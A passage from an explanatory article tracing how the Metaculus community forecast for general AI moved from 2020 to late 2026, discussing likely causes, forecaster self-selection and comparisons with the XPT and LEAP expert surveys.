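| Between July and October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | 26 March 2028 to October 2036 | Metaculus |
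| 6 December 2026 | 15 April 2030 | – | Metaculus |

The two values for early 2025 are compatible only if the median moved 15 months earlier within a few weeks. Over the following year, the forecast moved later by 2.3 or 3.6 years, depending on which value is the starting point.

### The early values

Another set of early values in circulation comes from forum comments: about 2032 in late 2020, 2047 in October 2021 and 2036 in April 2022. These almost certainly belong to the weakly general AI question. One commenter described the four tasks as almost solved, which does not fit well with the general AI question, where a robot must build a model Ferrari. The commenters were also discussing a six-year drop to 2036, which implies an earlier value of 2042, and The Decoder gives October 2042 as the weakly general AI question's median at around that time.

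In *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, a 2023 discussion on LessWrong, a user plotted the forecast history of the general AI question and fitted a straight line to the part from the start of 2022. The forecast date on that line fell by 16 years per calendar year and would have matched the current date on 31 October 2023. This implies that the line stood at about 2053 at the start of 2022 and about 2048 that April. The April figure is twelve years later than the forum's.

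In the plot, the median moves later through 2021 and then earlier. A second line, fitted to the whole history, starts at about 2054 in August 2020. The actual median probably started somewhat earlier, perhaps in the 2040s, because it rose before it fell.

### From 50 years to five?

According to 80,000 Hours, the Metaculus forecast fell from 50 years away in 2020 to five years away in 2024. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, similarly shows the median moving from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The later figures are right, but the 2020 figures are doubtful.

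A chart in ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2024* (2024) gives an average of 80 years to general AI before OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3, and 50 years around the announcement. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, almost three months before the general AI question opened. According to a note under the chart, part of the line is estimated from forecasts for a "weaker benchmark", presumably the weakly general AI question. The 80-year figure must be one of these estimates, and so must the 50-year figure if it refers to the day of the announcement.

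Spring 2022 is a safer starting point for measuring the change. The median forecast on the general AI question was about 35 years away then, and about five years away by February 2025.

The median forecast moved about 26 years earlier between spring 2022 and spring 2023. Most of that change, about 17 years, had happened by 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The remaining eight or nine years came in the months around the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. ARK Invest puts the forecast number of years until general AI at 34 when Google demonstrated LaMDA 2 in May 2022, 18 at ChatGPT's release and 8 at GPT-4's. These figures correspond to about 2056, 2040 and 2031, which agree well with the table.

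The reason the forecast began to fall is less clear. One reader of the LessWrong plot saw the turn in December 2021 but couldn't think of an event to explain it, since impressive models such as PaLM and DALL-E 2 only appeared the following spring. Another thought the data were too noisy to identify a month, and suggested chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step, as a possible cause. If The Decoder is right that the forecast was mid-2057 in spring 2022, most of the fall came after PaLM and DALL-E 2 appeared, which makes them a more plausible cause.

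### Why the date moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026

Wiblin attributes the later dates mainly to disappointment with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People had hoped that training on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, would also make models better at messier work such as organising an event. By late 2025 this had happened less than they had hoped. Much of the improvement also seemed to come from giving models more time to think, which costs money on every question, and companies could not keep multiplying that time. He says he isn't sure this explains the change in opinion. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowers the odds of early automation for a related reason. Its author had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 quite plausible, and it didn't come.

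Opinion shifted again within weeks. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, identifies the main surprise as the ability of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to carry out substantial programming projects on its own. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of software tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people. That length had doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months since. Wiblin also withdrew part of his earlier argument about costs after an analysis found that AI systems still completed METR's tasks for around 3% of what a person would cost. He brought his own forecast forward by about a year.

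The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports a similar change. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 for when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

In November, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, with AI itself responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by moving their forecasts for fully automated AI research to 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists others who revised their views, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose doubts were a prominent part of the pessimism of 2025.

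The Metaculus page lists the post by Lifland and colleagues among its "key factors" and labels it "Hastens". These labels are not very reliable, though. The same list labels a collapse in AI funding as hastening general AI and reliable AI agents as delaying it, which looks backwards.

This is decent evidence about why people interested in AI changed their minds, but it is mostly about programming and AI research. The question also requires a robot to assemble a model car. The news is relevant to that requirement only if better AI research also speeds up robotics, which is plausible but is a further assumption.

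#### New forecasters or new opinions?

The median can change without any forecaster changing their mind. During the drop of April 2022, the number of forecasters rose from 284 to 354 within a month. These figures come from the same forum discussion, so they too probably describe the weakly general AI question. The newcomers could have had a large effect because the community prediction gives more weight to recent forecasts. If their 70 forecasts were the 70 most recent, they would carry almost nine tenths of the weight under the present formula.

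New forecasters could in principle also have moved the general AI forecast in 2026. The question had about 1,800 forecasters in March and 1,900 later in the year, and the newest 100 of those 1,900 carry about 70% of the weight. But FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked named forecasters over time, which removes the effect of newcomers. Most of those who updated during 2025 moved later, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier. The Metaculus forecast followed the same pattern, so a real change of opinion is the better explanation for these two years. Separating the two effects for 2022 would require the individual forecasts.

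#### Changes to the wording

Adding the APPS coding requirement made the general AI question harder and may have contributed to the rise in 2021. If the forum's figures belong to the weakly general AI question, the new requirement can't fully explain the rise, because that question's forecast also moved later, from about 2032 to 2047, without a known change in its requirements.

Dropping the 75% minimum for each MMLU subject should have made the forecast date earlier, but probably by very little. Forecasters who expected the robot or the Turing test to be the last requirement met had no reason to change their forecasts.

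### The same date, but less time to wait

The median dates forecast in February 2025 and December 2026 are only 11 days apart, but the time remaining until the median date fell from 5.1 years to 3.4 years.

The median date was the same in December 2026 as in February 2025, which implies that forecasters had come to expect considerably faster progress. In February 2025, they gave a 25% chance to a date before 10 October 2026. If they had since learned only that no qualifying system had appeared by then, they would have had to rule out those earlier dates and spread their belief over the remaining 75%. The new median would have been the point that had been at 62.5% in the old distribution (25% plus half of 75%), between April 2030 and April 2038. If the probability thins out smoothly over those years, that point is around 2033. The actual median in December 2026 was about three years earlier.

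The same effect explains some of the movement in 2025. A year without a qualifying system would have moved the median perhaps a year later, even with no disappointing news.

### Can the next move be predicted?

In the LessWrong trend line for the forecast's whole history, the predicted date moves 5.5 years earlier each calendar year and matches the calendar date on 9 October 2025. In the steeper line, which covers 2022 onwards, the two match on 31 October 2023. Both dates have passed and the question remains open. The forecast had already stopped following either line. It moved only about a year and a half earlier between spring 2023 and February 2025, and then moved later.

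The lines were based on the assumption that people would keep being surprised in the same direction and by the same amount. ARK Invest's chart also includes a projection of this kind, in which the forecasting error continues, alongside one based on the forecast as it stands.

If such a line could reliably predict how the forecast will change, the current forecast would be faulty. Someone who gives a 30% chance of general AI by 2030, and is sure they will say 50% next month, already has a reason to say 50% today. Today's probability for a fixed date should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster expects to hold later. FutureSearch applies this to its own author, who felt he knew which way his forecast would move next and took that as a reason to change it immediately.

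A few large surprises can produce a run of changes in one direction, so such a run doesn't prove that anyone could have predicted the changes. A LessWrong commenter read the plot as one steep drop in early 2022 with little movement afterwards. Since 2020, the median has moved later, earlier, later and earlier again. This looks more like a series of overreactions or real surprises than a steady bias, but the dates alone aren't enough to tell which.

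### How reliable is the number?

#### Who is forecasting

The forecasters are self-selected, and 80,000 Hours thinks they are unusually interested in AI. Such people may expect AI to arrive sooner than other people do. In the 2022 tournament that Hadshar describes, teams of forecasters also cited an optimistic bias on Metaculus as an argument for later dates.

However, recent results favour the enthusiasts. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of outcomes. The general public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on mainly political questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. For example, most forecasters expected AI to manage three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and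 it did so in April. These results weaken the case for distrusting people who follow AI closely, but they are again about software and don't test how well those people predict robotics.

#### Learning from mistakes

Sarma and colleagues credit Metaculus with good calibration on resolved questions, meaning events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. They add that accuracy on short-term questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on an unprecedented event. Because the general AI question hasn't resolved, a forecaster who was badly wrong about it in 2020 still has no final score to learn from.

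The 25% point from February 2025 has passed without a known qualifying system, but this is only weak evidence against the forecast, since an event with a 25% chance usually doesn't happen. Questions that resolve sooner, on coding, robot assembly or long conversations, would better test the forecasters' judgement.

#### Forecasting the criteria or an idea of AGI

People may also be forecasting their own idea of AGI instead of the four requirements, and comparing questions gives some reason to suspect this. The Metaculus copy from between July and October 2026 has a median of 3 September 2027 for weakly general AI, and 28.1 months from then to the first superintelligent AI. Adding the two gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. It would be odd for superintelligence to come first, unless forecasters think it could arrive without being able to build the car.

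This check is rough because medians can't strictly be added together, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, compared with 1,900 for general AI. But commenters noticed a similar inconsistency in 2023, so it isn't limited to one day's forecasts.

Forecasters clearly distinguish between the two general AI questions. The general AI median was about 12 years later than the weakly general one in October 2022, nearly six years later in spring 2023 and a little over three years later in the 2026 copy. If everyone were ignoring the criteria, the medians should be much closer. The forecast probably reflects the requirements in broad terms, but it doesn't show that each forecaster has estimated how long it will take to meet the Ferrari assembly requirement.

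### Other groups, other definitions

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) over four months in 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for good ones. The median date for "advanced AI" was 2060 among the 32 to 34 superforecasters who answered and 2046 among the 23 to 24 experts who did.

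80,000 Hours says that this question used the same definition as Metaculus. Hadshar says that it included only some of the general AI question's requirements, and the question's text supports her. It required a two-hour adversarial Turing test, broad expertise and skill on the APPS interview problems, but replaced the model car task with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. She considers it easier than the general AI question and harder than the weakly general one.

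When the tournament's forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, the Metaculus median for the harder task was 2040, 20 years before the superforecasters' date for the easier one. Because the tasks differed in difficulty, the disagreement was larger than the 20-year gap. Todd's results since then suggest that the superforecasters were too cautious about software. But the tournament ended before ChatGPT was released, and many of the superforecasters would presumably give earlier dates now.

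A more recent comparison comes from the same institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveyed in April and May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Respondents estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. They also estimated the year, assuming this happened.

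The median expert gave an 80% chance that it happens by 2100, with a median year of 2050 if it does. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with 2047. These years leave out the remaining 20%, whereas the Metaculus median includes the chance that it never happens. For the experts, a 50% chance overall corresponds to 62.5% of the conditional distribution (50/80). That distribution reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so the comparable median is roughly 2057.

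That is about 25 years later than the Metaculus forecast that spring, even though the LEAP definition doesn't require a robot. However, LEAP's standard for office work is far higher. Some of the gap must also come from differences between LEAP's panel and Metaculus's volunteers, but we can't tell how much from the two surveys.
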